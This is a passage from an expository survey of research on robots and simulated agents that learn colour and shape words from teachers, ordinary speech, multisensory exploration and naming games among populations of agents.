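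Majnik and colleagues also had their learner generate its own examples. It samples random points in the feature space, finds the ones it is least sure about, samples again around those, and repeats. This can find gaps in its knowledge that the objects on the table would not reveal. But the learner usually cannot convert a point in feature space back into an object to ask the teacher about, so it has to use the most similar object available.

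### What the scripted test counted

Skočaj and colleagues tested the complete robot, George, in ten runs of a fixed script. In each run, the teacher put two household objects on the table, far enough apart that George could see only one at a time. George was supposed to examine the object in view, ask about it or learn on its own, look around to find the other object, and then request a third. At the end, the teacher asked three questions. George could answer one directly, but had to clarify the others by naming another property ("Do you mean the tea box?") or by pointing.

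George carried out 74 of the 75 learning actions that the researchers expected from its design. It succeeded in all 18 cases where the teacher volunteered a label, all 9 where it labelled an object itself, and all 16 that involved a request for a new object. The one failure was among the 32 cases where it should have learned by asking about an object in view. George also answered all 20 of the teacher's questions that needed no pointing, and 7 of the 10 that did. In two of the three that failed, the arm pointed correctly but the software did not register that it had finished. In the third, the teacher asked for an object's colour, and George asked whether the teacher meant the red one.

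These figures measure whether George asked questions and updated its categories at the right moments. Skočaj and colleagues did not evaluate the learned categories or recognition accuracy in this test, and they loaded weakly trained categories before each run so that George could take part in the conversation. George could have learned a badly distorted "red" and still scored just as well. Evidence on how well it learns comes from other experiments, in which a program replaced the human teacher.

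### How well George learns, and how much the teacher has to do

Those experiments needed hundreds of examples and several repetitions, which the researchers judged impractical for a human teacher. In *A system for interactive learning in dialogue with a tutor*, published in 2011, Skočaj, Kristan and colleagues photographed 129 objects to make 1,120 labelled images, and fed these to George in place of images from its live camera. The simulated teacher described each of 500 training images, using eight colour words and two shape words. At the end George recognised 92.4 percent of the test images correctly. Most of its errors were between categories with no sharp boundary, such as orange and yellow or pink and red. Ten people who labelled the same images agreed with the training labels 93.27 percent of the time, about as often as George did, and disagreed in much the same places.

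They then compared teacher-led and robot-led learning of the eight colours, running the learning part of George alone on 624 training images. They charged the teacher 3 bits for naming a colour, since 3 bits are enough to pick one of eight, and 1 bit for answering yes or no. There were four arrangements:

- The teacher labelled every image, in random order.
- The teacher labelled every image, one colour at a time.
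- The teacher presented images at random without labels, and the robot asked whether its guess was right. After a "no" the teacher also gave the right colour.
- The robot said which colour it wanted to see next, and the teacher supplied a labelled example.

All four ended at 96 percent, against 92 percent for a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. The researchers attribute most of the improvement on the earlier 92.4 percent to different settings for choosing features. The 96 percent is higher than the agreement between the ten people and the training labels, as expected if the robot had learned that one labeller's own borders between colours.

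The arrangements reached top accuracy at different speeds, and the robot needed the fewest bits from its teacher when it asked yes/no questions. This is partly due to how the bits are counted. Assuming that a "no" plus the right colour takes 1 + 3 = 4 bits, a yes/no question takes 4 − 3*q* bits on average, where *q* is the chance that the guess is right. That is less than the 3 bits for a label once the robot guesses right more than one time in three, which happens early with eight colours.

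Teaching one colour at a time was by far the slowest, because for some colours most of the examples came near the end. A person could easily teach this way in practice, for instance by showing all the red things before any blue ones. Letting the robot request colours worked about as well as random order, with the benefit that the teacher doesn't have to think about the order.

### A robot that is sure and wrong

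An earlier simulation gave a less favourable picture of robot-led learning. In *Formalization of different learning strategies in a continuous learning framework*, Skočaj, Kristan and Leonardis compared four levels of teacher involvement: the teacher described everything, corrected the robot's mistakes, answered only when asked, or did not take part. They used six words, 400 training images and 100 test images, with 100 repetitions. They scored the robot's answers on the test images out of 600, with half marks for "probably".

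The robot's score came close to 600 both when the teacher described everything and when the teacher corrected mistakes, though it improved slightly sooner with corrections. Its final score was lower when the teacher only answered questions. When the teacher wasn't involved, the robot failed to improve because, without good initial knowledge, it was training itself on its own errors.

The robot that asks scored lower in the earlier simulation, whereas asking was the best arrangement in the 2011 result, probably because the robot handled its confident guesses differently. In the earlier simulation it labelled such objects itself and learned from those labels, but in the 2011 description it checks its guess with the teacher. If the robot asks only when it is in doubt and the teacher speaks only when asked, the teacher never corrects the robot's confident mistakes. The table above shows one such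 mistake, where the robot is nearly certain that a yellow object is red.

Corrections catch these errors, but someone has to watch for them. Skočaj and colleagues put a price on that. The teacher's cost for one object is

*TC* = *N*inf · *C*inf + *N*ans · *C*ans + *C*level

where *N*inf is the number of labels the teacher gives, *N*ans is the number of yes/no answers, and *C*level is the cost of paying attention. They set a label at 1, a yes or no at 0.25, listening for questions at 0.25, and working out what the robot currently believes at 2. Naming an object's colour and shape therefore costs 2, and so does merely checking the robot's beliefs before correcting anything. With these prices, correcting mistakes can never be cheaper than describing everything. If the robot says its guesses aloud, they argue, the teacher only has to listen, the price of checking falls to 0.25, and correcting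 becomes the cheaper of the two.

The ranking thus depends on one number that the researchers chose rather than measured. Their papers also differ slightly on the other values, since a label counts four times as much as a yes or no in one and three times as much in the other. The broad result still holds, though. In *Comparing different learning approaches in categorical knowledge acquisition*, Skočaj, Majnik and colleagues (2012) again found that learners that choose their own examples do better than passive ones, and that it helps if whoever chooses takes into account what the learner already knows.

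### An agent that has to learn when to stop asking

Unlike George, the dialogue agent in *Training an Adaptive Dialogue Policy for Interactive Learning of Visually Grounded Word Meanings* (Yu, Eshghi and Lemon, 2016) has no built-in knowledge that colours exclude each other. It has a separate yes/no classifier for each word, and nobody tells it that "red" and "blue" are both colours.

George's probabilities for the colours and the unknown model have to add up to 1, so evidence for red is also evidence against blue. Separate classifiers score each word independently, so an object may score high on both "red" and "orange", or low on every word, without contradiction. But an agent with separate classifiers has no built-in reason to take "this is red" to mean that the object isn't blue, so it depends more on a teacher who says "no" explicitly.

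Yu, Eshghi and Lemon compared versions of their agent as it learned from a simulated teacher in typed dialogue. In some versions the agent led the conversation, and in others the teacher did. Some versions could state how confident they were and use this to decide what to ask. Some could handle the short, incomplete turns of ordinary talk, such as "red?" used as a whole question. All of these differences affected the balance between accuracy and the teacher's effort, which they measured much as Skočaj and colleagues had proposed. An agent that leads and uses its confidence takes less effort to teach, because it skips questions about words it is already sure of.

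The weakness, as with George in the earlier simulation, is that a beginner's confidence is unreliable. An agent that trusts it too soon stops asking while its categories are still poor, and one that never trusts it keeps asking for confirmation of things it knows. Yu, Eshghi and Lemon therefore let the agent learn how much confidence to require. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out different behaviour and receives a numerical reward, here one that weighs its accuracy against the teacher's effort. In *Learning how to learn* (2017), they trained it further to handle the conversation as a whole. The learned policy gave a better trade-off than their hand-written rules, including rules that adapted over time.

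Which trade-off is better depends on how much effort each kind of answer takes. If giving a label took a real teacher no more effort than saying "yes", yes/no questions would lose most of their advantage, and the best policy would probably be different.

### How people actually teach

The 2017 agent's teacher was simulated, but it was based on human conversations, which Yu, Eshghi, Mills and Lemon (2017) describe in *The BURCHAK Corpus*. Pairs of people chatted by text, character by character, while one taught the other invented words for colours and shapes, such as "burchak" for square. They interrupted each other, typed at the same time, hedged and corrected themselves mid-sentence. The researchers built the simulated teacher from the statistics of these chats, and its turns matched those in the real data 78 percent of the time.

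That is decent evidence that the program phrases things the way these people did. It is weaker evidence about teaching a robot, because the learners in the chats were human, and a teacher who knows this can take a lot for granted. The match also concerns single turns, while the results on George depend on features of the whole lesson, such as the order of the examples and how often the teacher makes mistakes.

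In *Why Robots Should Be Social* (2015), people taught word meanings to a physical, child-like robot in a simple turn-taking game. With some teachers, but not others, the robot used social cues to indicate what to teach it next. It learned faster and better when it gave the cues. The effect depended on the teacher, since women tended to respond to the cues and men were less receptive. Teachers also adjusted their lessons to how well the robot was doing.

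The George simulations test only a random teacher and a fully obedient one, who produces a red object whenever the robot asks for red. People fall between these extremes. Some will give a robot what it signals it needs, but the robot also needs a way of learning that works without the cooperation of the others.

The largest gap between simulated and real teachers may be in how they use silence. Real teachers may withhold help on purpose, as Hilpert and colleagues noted, but the simulated teachers can't signal anything this way. They are silent only because the program gives them no turn unless the robot asks a question, and they always answer its questions correctly.

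## Learning from the way people ordinarily describe objects

George and the Michigan arm learned from people who were deliberately teaching them. Most of what people say about objects is less helpful. In one recording, a caregiver playing with a baby and a toy dog says "He's gonna hide behind my shoe", which names the shoe but not the dog. A robot that could learn from ordinary talk would need far fewer lessons, but it would have to work out which words describe what it sees and which property each one names.

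### Sounds and shapes that predict each other

*Learning words from sights and sounds* (Roy and Pentland, 2002) describes CELL (Cross-channel Early Lexical Learning), a program built to learn words from speech addressed to babies. The researchers recorded six caregivers playing with infants of eight to eleven months, using one toy at a time from a set of balls, dogs, shoes, keys, horses, cars and trucks. They asked the caregivers to play naturally, not to teach. Each caregiver produced about 1,300 utterances, and only about one word in 13 referred directly to a toy. CELL received each utterance as sound, without a transcript, together with 15 camera images of the toy in play.

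CELL starts with some built-in abilities. A neural network trained on other recordings estimates the probability of each of 40 English speech sounds at each moment, though it identifies the sound correctly less than 60 percent of the time. CELL treats any stretch of speech as a possible word if it contains a vowel and starts and ends at a boundary between sounds. For shape, CELL measures the distance between every pair of points on an object's outline and the angle between the edges there, then tallies the results. The tally stays the same when the object moves, turns in the image or changes size.

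CELL then uses two filters to find words. The first keeps the last five utterances and their images in a short-term memory. If a stretch of speech recurs there while a similar shape is in view, CELL stores the sound and the shape together as a guess. Caregivers often repeat themselves, so this filter finds many real names, but it also produces wrong guesses, such as pairing "the" with a ball.

The second filter compares all the stored guesses by *mutual information*, which measures how much the presence or absence of one thing tells you about the presence or absence of another:

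*I*(*A*; *V*) = Σ *P*(*a*, *v*) · log₂ [ *P*(*a*, *v*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*v*)) ]

For a candidate word, *A* is 1 if a stored guess sounds like the candidate and 0 if it does not, *V* does the same for shape, and the sum runs over the four combinations. Suppose CELL has stored 100 guesses, 14 of which have a dog-like shape (the numbers are made up):

| Candidate | Guesses with this sound | Guesses with a dog shape | Guesses with both | Mutual information |
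| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dog" | 10 | 14 | 9 | 0.26 bits |
| "yeah" | 20 | 14 | 3 | 0.0001 bits |

If "yeah" had nothing to do with dogs, we would expect 2.8 guesses to contain both by chance, and 3 do. CELL therefore discards "yeah" and keeps "dog".

These counts depend on how alike two shapes or two sounds must be to match. CELL tries many limits for each and keeps the pair that gives the highest mutual information. If the limit for shape is too tight, it excludes most other dogs. If it is too loose, it lets in shoes, and the sound no longer predicts the shape. The way caregivers use the word "dog" therefore helps determine how far the category extends, although nobody tells CELL whether a particular animal is a dog.

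Roy and Pentland took the 15 highest-scoring words for each caregiver and compared them with those from a version that ignored the images and looked only for recurring sounds. On average, 72 percent of CELL's items were single English words, compared with 31 percent for the sound-only version, and 57 percent also had the right meaning, compared with 13 percent. So the images helped CELL find the words as well as their meanings. The share with the right meaning ranged from 25 percent for one caregiver to 84 percent for another. The scoring was also fairly generous, since it counted "fire" as correct when CELL linked it to a fire truck.

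Roy and Pentland had also made the problem much easier. They used video to match each utterance to the toy in play, and CELL never saw two objects at once. CELL measured only shape in this experiment, so it could not have learned a colour word.

*Grounded Spoken Language Acquisition* (Roy, 2003) provides the evidence on colour, from a robot running the same program. The robot divides each pixel's red, green and blue readings by their sum, so the red cube at (200, 40, 40) and the same cube in shadow at (100, 20, 20) both come out as 0.71 red and 0.14 green. In a pilot experiment, one person described eight objects to the robot in 100 spoken utterances. The robot searched for colour words and shape words separately, and also learned that English puts colour words before shape words. It could then describe an apple as a "red ball" without having heard the phrase. However, one cooperative speaker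 facing a robot is much easier to learn from than six caregivers at play.

### A parser and classifiers that train each other

CELL ties one sound to one kind of appearance and does not interpret whole sentences. In *Learning Visually-Grounded Words and Syntax for a Scene Description Task*, Roy went further and used examples of people's descriptions to train a program to describe computer-generated scenes. Matuszek, FitzGerald and colleagues (2012), in *A Joint Model of Language and Perception for Grounded Attribute Learning*, worked on the opposite task with real objects. Their program is given a sentence such as "Here are the yellow ones" and a table of toys, and has to pick out the objects the sentence describes.

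A Kinect camera filmed a person gesturing at some of the objects on a table (wooden blocks, plastic food and building bricks). Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then described the objects the person was pointing at. This produced 142 scenes with 1,003 sentences, covering six colours and six shapes.

The program has three parts. A semantic parser turns a sentence *x* into a logical expression *z*, such as "the objects that are red and are cubes", and gives a probability to each possible expression. A set of classifiers, one per colour or shape, gives the probability that each object belongs to its category. The possible yes/no answers of all the classifiers for all the objects *O* make up what Matuszek and colleagues call a possible world, *w*. The third part applies the expression to that world and reads off which objects it selects. The probability that the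 sentence describes a particular set of objects *G* is then

*P*(*G* | *x*, *O*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *x*) · *P*(*w* | *O*) · *P*(*G* | *z*, *w*)

summed over all expressions and worlds. The last factor is 1 if the expression selects exactly the set *G* in that world, and 0 otherwise.

This factor lets the program learn without anyone labelling the words. The training data includes which objects the person pointed at, so the program can rule out every combination of expression and world that would have selected a different set. The remaining combinations give it information about both the words and the objects.

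When a sentence contains an unknown word, the program considers linking it to a category it already has, to one of several new classifiers that start out blank, or to nothing at all. It then repeats the following steps for each scene:

1. The parser lists the most probable expressions for the sentence, including the different readings of any unknown word.
2. The program works out how probable each expression and world is, given the objects the person pointed at.
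3. It adjusts the parser towards the more probable expressions.
4. It adjusts the classifiers towards the answers that those expressions require, weighted by their probability.

For example, suppose a person points at a yellow block but not a green one and says "this is yellow". The parser gives equal probability, 0.5, to two new classifiers for the word "yellow", N1 and N2. N1 has already drifted towards yellow things and gives the yellow block a probability of 0.8 and the green one 0.2, while N2 gives both 0.5. The correct classifier should accept the yellow block and reject the green one, so the reading with N1 scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the reading with N2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. After rescaling, N1 has a probability of 72 percent, so the parser shifts "yellow" towards it. The program went through its data ten times, so small shifts like this could add up.

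The objects that nobody points at also provide negative examples, which a description alone lacks. However, the program counts every such object as a negative example, even when the description fits it. If a person points at two of three yellow blocks and says "these are yellow", a classifier that correctly accepts all three gets no credit.

In one run, the program linked "red", "green" and "blue" each to its own new colour classifier, and "cube" and "triangle" to shape classifiers. It linked "thing", "that" and "toys" to no classifier. It can therefore learn from how people use a new word whether the word names a colour or a shape, whereas the Michigan agent has to ask its teacher.

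### What the program had before it started

Before the program learned these words, Matuszek and colleagues trained its parser and classifiers separately on sentences about six of the twelve colours and shapes. They labelled each sentence with the correct logical expression and the correct output of every classifier. In a test on one split of the data, the program learned new words poorly when this first stage used fewer than 150 annotated sentences, but adding more beyond that made little difference. The researchers had also decided in advance that colour classifiers would use the camera's colour readings and shape classifiers its depth readings.

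Matuszek and colleagues used the other six colours and shapes for the test. They trained the program on 80 percent of the data for these, with only the pointed-at objects as labels, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. They repeated this ten times with the training data in different orders and compared the full program with two reduced versions. Precision is the share of selected objects that were correct, recall is the share of correct objects that the program selected, and F1 combines the two.

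| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full program | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Classifiers with a hand-made list of synonyms | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Parser only, with no new classifiers | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The parser-only version was bound to fail because it had no way to learn what a new word meant. The version given a list of synonyms was a stronger competitor, and when it did select an object, it was right more often than the full program. But it learned only from scenes whose descriptions used a single set of synonyms, so it probably couldn't learn from a phrase like "orange cube". The full program could, because its parser splits such phrases into parts.

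In a sample run, the new colour classifiers were 97 percent accurate and the new shape classifiers 74 percent, with "cube" and "cylinder" hard to tell apart. The Michigan arm had the same trouble with shape, although its teacher named the property and corrected every mistake. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the measurements than from how people supply the words.

### A robot that lifts, pushes and listens

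Every learner described so far has relied on a camera to perceive objects. Thomason, Sinapov and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Multi-Modal Grounded Linguistic Semantics by Playing “I Spy”*, gave a robot arm other ways to examine them. Before interacting with people, the robot handled 32 household containers, such as cups, bottles and cans, some empty and some with contents. It grasped, lifted, held, lowered, dropped, pressed and pushed each one five times, while recording the effort in its joints and the sound from a microphone. It also recorded its finger positions during each grasp and looked at each object from several angles.

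The robot then learned words by playing a version of "I Spy" with 42 people at the University of Texas at Austin. With four objects on the table, the person picked one and described it in a phrase, such as "silver, round, and empty". The robot dropped words like "and", treated each remaining word as a description of the object, and pointed at objects until it found the right one. That object became a positive example of every remaining word. On its own turn, the robot described an object, let the person guess it, and then asked whether a few other words fitted, favouring words it was unsure of, much as George does. The answers gave it negative examples.

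The robot had a separate classifier for each word and each combination of an action and a sense, such as the sound of dropping or the effort of lifting, which made 18 per word. Its overall score for word *p* and object *i* was

*G*ₚ(*i*) = Σ κ · *M*(*i*)

where *M* is the decision of one of the 18 classifiers, averaged over the five repetitions and lying between −1 and 1. The weight κ measures how well that classifier agrees with what people have said, beyond what chance would produce. For "fat", the best classifier turned out to be the sound of grasping, because the motors in the fingers stop sooner on a wide object. A designer who assigned senses to words by hand might well have missed that.

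Thomason and colleagues compared this robot with a version that used only the camera. They divided the objects into four groups of eight, and both versions always played with objects they had not trained on. Random guessing among four objects takes 2.5 guesses on average. After training on one group, the robot with all its senses needed significantly fewer, while the camera-only version never did significantly better than chance. On held-out objects, the F1 score for agreement with people across 74 words was 0.354 with all the senses and 0.196 with the camera alone.

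Both scores are low because most words had only a few examples. The robot's descriptions did not help either, since people needed about 2.5 guesses to find the object it described, whichever version they played with.

The extra senses helped most with "can", "tall" and "half-full", where they raised the F1 score by 0.86, 0.52 and 0.46. A camera cannot tell whether a closed bottle is half full, so a robot that can only see cannot learn "half-full" as people use it, however many descriptions it hears. Height is visible, but the camera-only version recorded colours, local surface shape and the output of an image-recognition network, none of which measures height directly. The arm can detect height because it meets a tall object early when it presses down. Better-chosen visual measurements would probably have closed much of the gap for "tall".

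The extra senses also misled the robot at times. It did worse on "pink" with touch and sound than without them, and its decisions about "blue" correlated with weight (*r* = 0.55), presumably because the blue objects in the set tended to be heavy. Its decisions about "water" correlated with weight even more strongly (*r* = 0.81). People had said "water bottle", and most of those bottles were at least half full. The link with weight held for the bottles the robot had handled, but the robot would be wrong about an empty water bottle or a heavy tin.

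### What stays the same from scene to scene

Psychologists call the principle behind these systems *cross-situational learning*. A word may be ambiguous in any one scene, but the learner can keep only what stays constant across all the scenes in which people use it. AILEEN, the later agent from Mohan's group, also learned this way, but from scenes that a teacher had chosen.

People can learn words like this. In a typical experiment, a participant hears two invented words while looking at two unfamiliar objects, with nothing to show which word names which object, and has to work out the pairs over many trials without feedback. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023) reviewed such studies in *What have we learned from 15 years of research on cross-situational word learning?* Adults can do the task, as can infants of 12 and 14 months. Psychologists have disagreed about whether learners gradually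 strengthen many associations at once, as CELL does, or hold a single guess and replace it when it fails. Roembke and colleagues favour a mixture of the two. They also point out that the experiments used few words and little ambiguity, and that most tested people only straight after learning.

A robot can use the same idea to find the property that a word names. Perera and Allen (2013), in *SALL-E*, measured how much each feature varies among the objects that people describe with a given word, and divided that by how much it varies among all objects. The word most likely names the feature with the lowest ratio. For example, objects that people call "red" vary widely in size and shape but little in colour. Their program also used what it had learned about one word to interpret another. If every tall block it has seen is blue, "tall" could refer to height or colour. But if it has also seen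 short blocks and learned that "blue" is a colour, it can attribute the tall blocks' shared colour to "blue" and infer that "tall" refers to height.

After five videos, each showing 15 to 20 objects, the program had linked 78 percent of its learned words to the right kind of feature. Its descriptions reached an F1 score of 0.74, against 0.70 when the researchers made the links by hand. On objects not seen in training, however, the handmade links scored higher, at 0.59 against 0.50 after three videos, so some of the program's links probably reflected the training objects more than the meanings of the words.

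### Slow, and at the mercy of the scenes

The standard objection to cross-situational learning is that it takes too long. In *Learning colour words is slow* (2005), Vogt and Smith reported that simulated learners were much faster with corrective feedback. They considered the slowness of cross-situational learning realistic, because by one estimate children need more than 1,000 trials to learn "red", "green" and "yellow". Realistic or not, slow learning is a drawback for a robot's owner.

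Reisenauer, Smith and Blythe (2013), in *Stochastic dynamics of lexicon learning in an uncertain and nonuniform world*, analysed how quickly a learner acquires words if it rules out a meaning as soon as someone uses the word without that meaning being present. A wrong meaning that is present in a fraction *a* of the word's uses survives *n* uses with probability *a*ⁿ. The wrong meaning that is present most often survives longest, and they showed that it alone determines the learning time. If half the red things a robot hears about are apples, seven uses of "red" bring the chance of still confusing "red" with "apple" below 1 percent. If 90 percent are apples, it takes 44 uses, at 99 percent it takes 459, and if all of them are apples, the robot can never rule out "apple" as the meaning of "red".

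They reply that learners can assume no two words have the same meaning. Once the robot has learned "apple" from green apples, it can rule out that meaning for "red", which may in turn settle the meanings of other words. In their model, this assumption is enough to make learning as fast as possible, with the whole vocabulary learned in about the time it takes to hear every word once. Learning becomes slower than this only when the wrong meaning that most often accompanies each word is present in at least 99.99 percent of the word's uses.

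This is a strong result, but it depends on generous assumptions. The right meaning is always among the candidates, every wrong candidate is the meaning of some other word, and the language has no synonyms. The learner also chooses from ready-made meanings, whereas a robot must also find the borders of its categories. Comparing scenes can show that "red" is a colour without showing where red ends and orange begins. Vogt and Smith mention unpublished simulations in which learners' categories differed more from one another without feedback than with it.

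Roesler (2020), in *Unsupervised Online Grounding of Natural Language during Human-Robot Interactions*, taught a real robot words that included synonyms. A person put an object in front of the robot, gave an instruction such as "please lift up the red soda", and then steered its arm through the action. The robot sorted the shapes, colours and actions it had recorded into clusters and counted how often each word occurred with each cluster. It paired words with clusters from the highest count down, giving every cluster one word before adding any of the remaining words as synonyms. The robot had learned all 45 words correctly after 125 instructions, and 43 of them on average after 75. It could not learn a word before hearing it, and "coffee" came up only once in the experiment.

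That success owes a lot to how the scenes were chosen. The 125 instructions covered every combination of five shapes, five colours and five actions exactly once, so no colour appeared with one shape more often than with another. Objects' properties are not so evenly mixed in homes, nor were they in the set of containers where the blue ones happened to be heavy. *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning* (2013) likewise suggests that variety of context plays a key role. In its experiment, the words that people met more often were not always the ones they learned best.

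One way to get variety is to use more data, and researchers have largely replaced this kind of training with models pretrained on huge numbers of captioned images. Another is to choose the scenes carefully. Krenn, Sadeghi and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Cross-Situational and Crossmodal Word Learning in Task-Oriented Scenarios*, describe a model that learns from only a few situations if someone systematically varies the objects on display, and that tolerates errors in recognising both objects and words. The person who varies the objects does part of a teacher's job without having to label anything or answer questions.

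## Simulated agents that come to share colour categories by naming them

The earlier learners all adjusted to people who already used their words in much the same way. If no speaker has a settled meaning for "red", a learner has no teacher to copy, and it is less clear how the group could come to agree. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, studied this situation with populations of simulated agents, programs that start without any colour categories or colour words. Their practical aim was to build robots that could talk to each other in places the designers could not foresee, such as a distant planet.

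Psychologists have offered three explanations of how people come to share colour categories. Nativists think people are born with the categories, so a child only has to learn their names. Empiricists think that people with similar eyes and similar surroundings learn similar categories on their own. Culturalists agree that eyes and surroundings matter, but think they aren't enough to make people's categories match, and that people also need to talk to each other. Steels and Belpaeme simulated all three and gave every agent identical colour vision, so any difference between agents had to come from something else.

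### Categories made of bell-shaped units

The agents' world consists of 1,269 Munsell chips, the matt colour samples that anthropologists use to study colour words. The simulation takes measurements of how much light each chip reflects at every wavelength from 380 to 800 nanometres and converts them into three coordinates: lightness, a position between green and red (*a*), and a position between blue and yellow (*b*). In this space, called CIE Lab, the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person.

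A category consists of one or more units. Each unit *j* has a centre *m*ⱼ somewhere in the space, and responds to a colour *x* with

*z*ⱼ(*x*) = exp(−½ Σ ((*x*ᵢ − *m*ⱼᵢ) / σ)²)

where the sum runs over the three coordinates. This is the same formula as for the distance-weighted votes in a nearest-neighbour classifier, with σ set at 10. The category's total response is

*y*(*x*) = Σ *w*ⱼ · *z*ⱼ(*x*)

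where each weight *w*ⱼ lies between 0 and 1. The agent puts a colour into whichever category responds most strongly. With several units, a category can have a lopsided shape. George's curves for colour words are also sums of small bells, but the area under each is always 1. Here a category can simply grow stronger, and it then takes in more of the colours around it.

### Telling one chip from three others

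In a *discrimination game*, a single agent sees four random chips, at least 50 units apart, and has to single out one of them, the topic. It sorts all four into categories and succeeds if the topic is alone in its category.

If the agent succeeds, it increases the weights of the units in the winning category, with the largest increases for the units that responded most to the topic. If it fails and has been succeeding in fewer than 95 percent of its games, it creates a new category centred on the topic. If it fails but has a higher success rate, it adds a unit at the topic to the category that responded best. All weights also shrink a little after every game, so unused categories fade away.

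Ten agents played 1,000 of these games without contact with each other, and their success rate rose to nearly 100 percent, compared with about 26 percent expected from random categories. Each agent had found a good way to divide up the colours, but their categories differed.

Steels and Belpaeme compare two agents by matching each category of one with the nearest category of the other and combining the gaps into an average distance. They ran five populations with the same settings but different random numbers. The average distance was 9.2–9.8 within a population and 10.1–11.3 between populations. Even this small difference may not be real, because by the formula they give, the within-population average includes each agent's comparison with itself, which counts as zero. With ten agents, that is 10 comparisons out of 100. Leaving them out raises the within-population range to 10.2–10.9, about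 the same as between populations, as one would expect of agents that never interact.

The nativist version replaces learning with evolution. Each agent is born with a fixed set of categories and plays 50 discrimination games. The more successful half survives, and each survivor leaves one copy of itself with a random change, such as an added or deleted category. After some generations, nearly all agents descend from the same few successful ones, so the population's categories are almost identical. A population that starts from different random numbers ends up with a different set.

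Evolution is also slow. When Steels and Belpaeme added four new colours to a simple world of seven, learning agents adapted within about two dozen games, while evolving agents took about 20 generations. A manufacturer could get the same uniformity at once by copying one robot's categories into all the others. Steels and Belpaeme would still expect problems, because cameras and their calibration differ between robots and fixed categories don't adapt when the surroundings change.

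### Guessing which chip the speaker means

The culturalist version adds a second agent and a word, using a *guessing game*. A speaker and a hearer look at the same four chips, but only the speaker knows which one is the topic. The speaker finds a category that singles out the topic and says the word most strongly linked to that category, inventing one from random syllables if necessary. The hearer takes the category most strongly linked to that word and points at the chip that the category responds to most. If the hearer is wrong or doesn't know the word, the speaker points at the right chip.

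Each link between a word and a category has a strength from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. After a successful game, both agents strengthen the link they used by 0.1 and weaken competing links by 0.1. After a failure, they weaken the link they used by 0.1. Weakening competing links gradually removes synonyms, and weakening links after failures removes words with two meanings.

Suppose agents A and B agree about greens, blues and purples but divide the warm colours differently. The numbers here are made up, and all the chips are equally light, so *a* and *b* are enough to specify a colour. A has a reddish category centred at (60, 35) and a yellow one at (0, 80). B has a red category at (65, 20) and a yellowish one at (25, 70). An orange chip at (45, 55) is closer to A's reddish category but to B's yellowish one. Both agents can easily tell the orange chip from a green, a blue and a purple one, so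 neither has a reason to change its categories when playing alone.

A now has to name the orange chip and invents the word "wabo" for its own reddish category. B doesn't know the word, so A points at the chip. B finds that its own yellowish category singles out the chip, and links "wabo" to that category with strength 0.5.

In a later game, the chips are red (70, 25), yellow (5, 80), green and blue. A wants the red one and says "wabo". B links that word to its yellowish category, which responds most to the yellow chip, so B points at that chip. A then points at the red one. B lowers the strength of the old link to 0.4 and adds a link from "wabo" to its red category with strength 0.5, so it will look for something red the next time it hears the word.

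The two agents still disagree about orange, but this seldom matters. If A calls the orange chip "wabo" when the others are green, blue and purple, B will choose correctly, because B uses "wabo" for red and orange is the closest of the four to red. When the chips are at least 50 units apart, the agents can disagree a good deal about colours and still succeed.

Both the agents' words and their categories change. Each successful guessing game strengthens the category the agent used, so categories that help it communicate survive and others fade. If a hearer has no category that singles out the topic, it creates one for the topic's colour. The colours an agent can distinguish therefore depend partly on which colours other agents have talked to it about.

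### What naming changed

Ten agents playing guessing games reached a communicative success of about 90 percent. Some failures always remain, because a chip may lie between two categories and two agents may assign it to different ones. The table gives the average distance between agents' categories under each of the three arrangements, with five populations for each.

| How agents get their categories | Within a population | Between populations |
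| --- | --- | --- |
| Each learns alone | 9.2–9.8 | 10.1–11.3 |
| Evolution, no words | 0.05–0.40 | 3.7–6.3 |
| Learning while naming | 0.30–0.55 | 3.8–6.1 |

Comparing the two columns is safer than comparing the rows, because the measure also falls when agents have more categories. That may be why two separate evolved populations look more alike than two solitary learners. In the last row, agents from different populations are roughly ten times as far apart as agents that have talked to each other.

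Steels and Belpaeme report that agents do worse when they learn their categories before the words, because by the time they start talking, their categories have drifted too far apart for communication to work. The agents have to learn both together. Steels and Belpaeme also tested whether a shared system lasts after the original agents are gone, by regularly replacing one agent in a population of five with a newcomer that knew nothing. With a replacement every 1,000 or every 200 games, newcomers learned the local words and categories and communication kept working. Replacing an agent every 20 games was too often and destabilised communication.

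The table shows that agents with the same sensors in the same world can still give a colour word different meanings. Every agent got the same three numbers for a given chip and followed the same learning rules. The populations differed only by chance, in which chips came up, in what order, and who spoke first. Yet "wabo" could cover reds in one population and reds plus half the oranges in another, and neither population would be wrong.

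The simulation makes it rather easy for naming to bring the agents' categories together, though. The chips are spread fairly evenly over the colours, leaving no natural gaps for boundaries, and widely spaced contexts don't force agents to draw boundaries precisely. In a commentary printed with the article, the neuroscientist Thomas Wachtler called the result almost trivial, because any kind of coupling will pull the agents together when nothing holds their categories in place. That is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but it is less of a problem for the claim that learners can diverge, since the solitary learners were free to settle on the same categories and did not.

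### Colours from photographs

Colours are spread less evenly in real surroundings than in a set of colour chips. A study by Serguei Yendrikhovskij found that a clustering algorithm, which groups similar measurements without any labels, extracted categories from natural images that resembled people's basic colours. If this result holds, people might share colour categories simply because they look at similar things.

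Steels and Belpaeme repeated the test with 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, 25,000 from photographs of buildings, streets and shops, and 25,000 random chip colours for comparison. Agents played discrimination games until they had 11 categories on average, the number of basic colour categories that the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay had proposed. The photographs made agents more alike. With Yendrikhovskij's clustering method, the distance between agents was about half that for random colours.

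But the agents still differed, and their categories were not especially close to people's. Categories from the natural photographs correlated with people's at 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement), those from the urban photographs at 0.58, and those from random colours at 0.56. Changing the colour space from CIE Lab to a similar one also moved the clusters considerably, which suggests that small differences in perception would too.

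So the statistics of the world partly account for the agents' shared colour categories. Language's contribution is harder to judge, because Steels and Belpaeme report no guessing games on these pixels. They advise engineers that naming is effective and takes few resources, and that it would be irrational not to use it.

### Is language for pointing things out?

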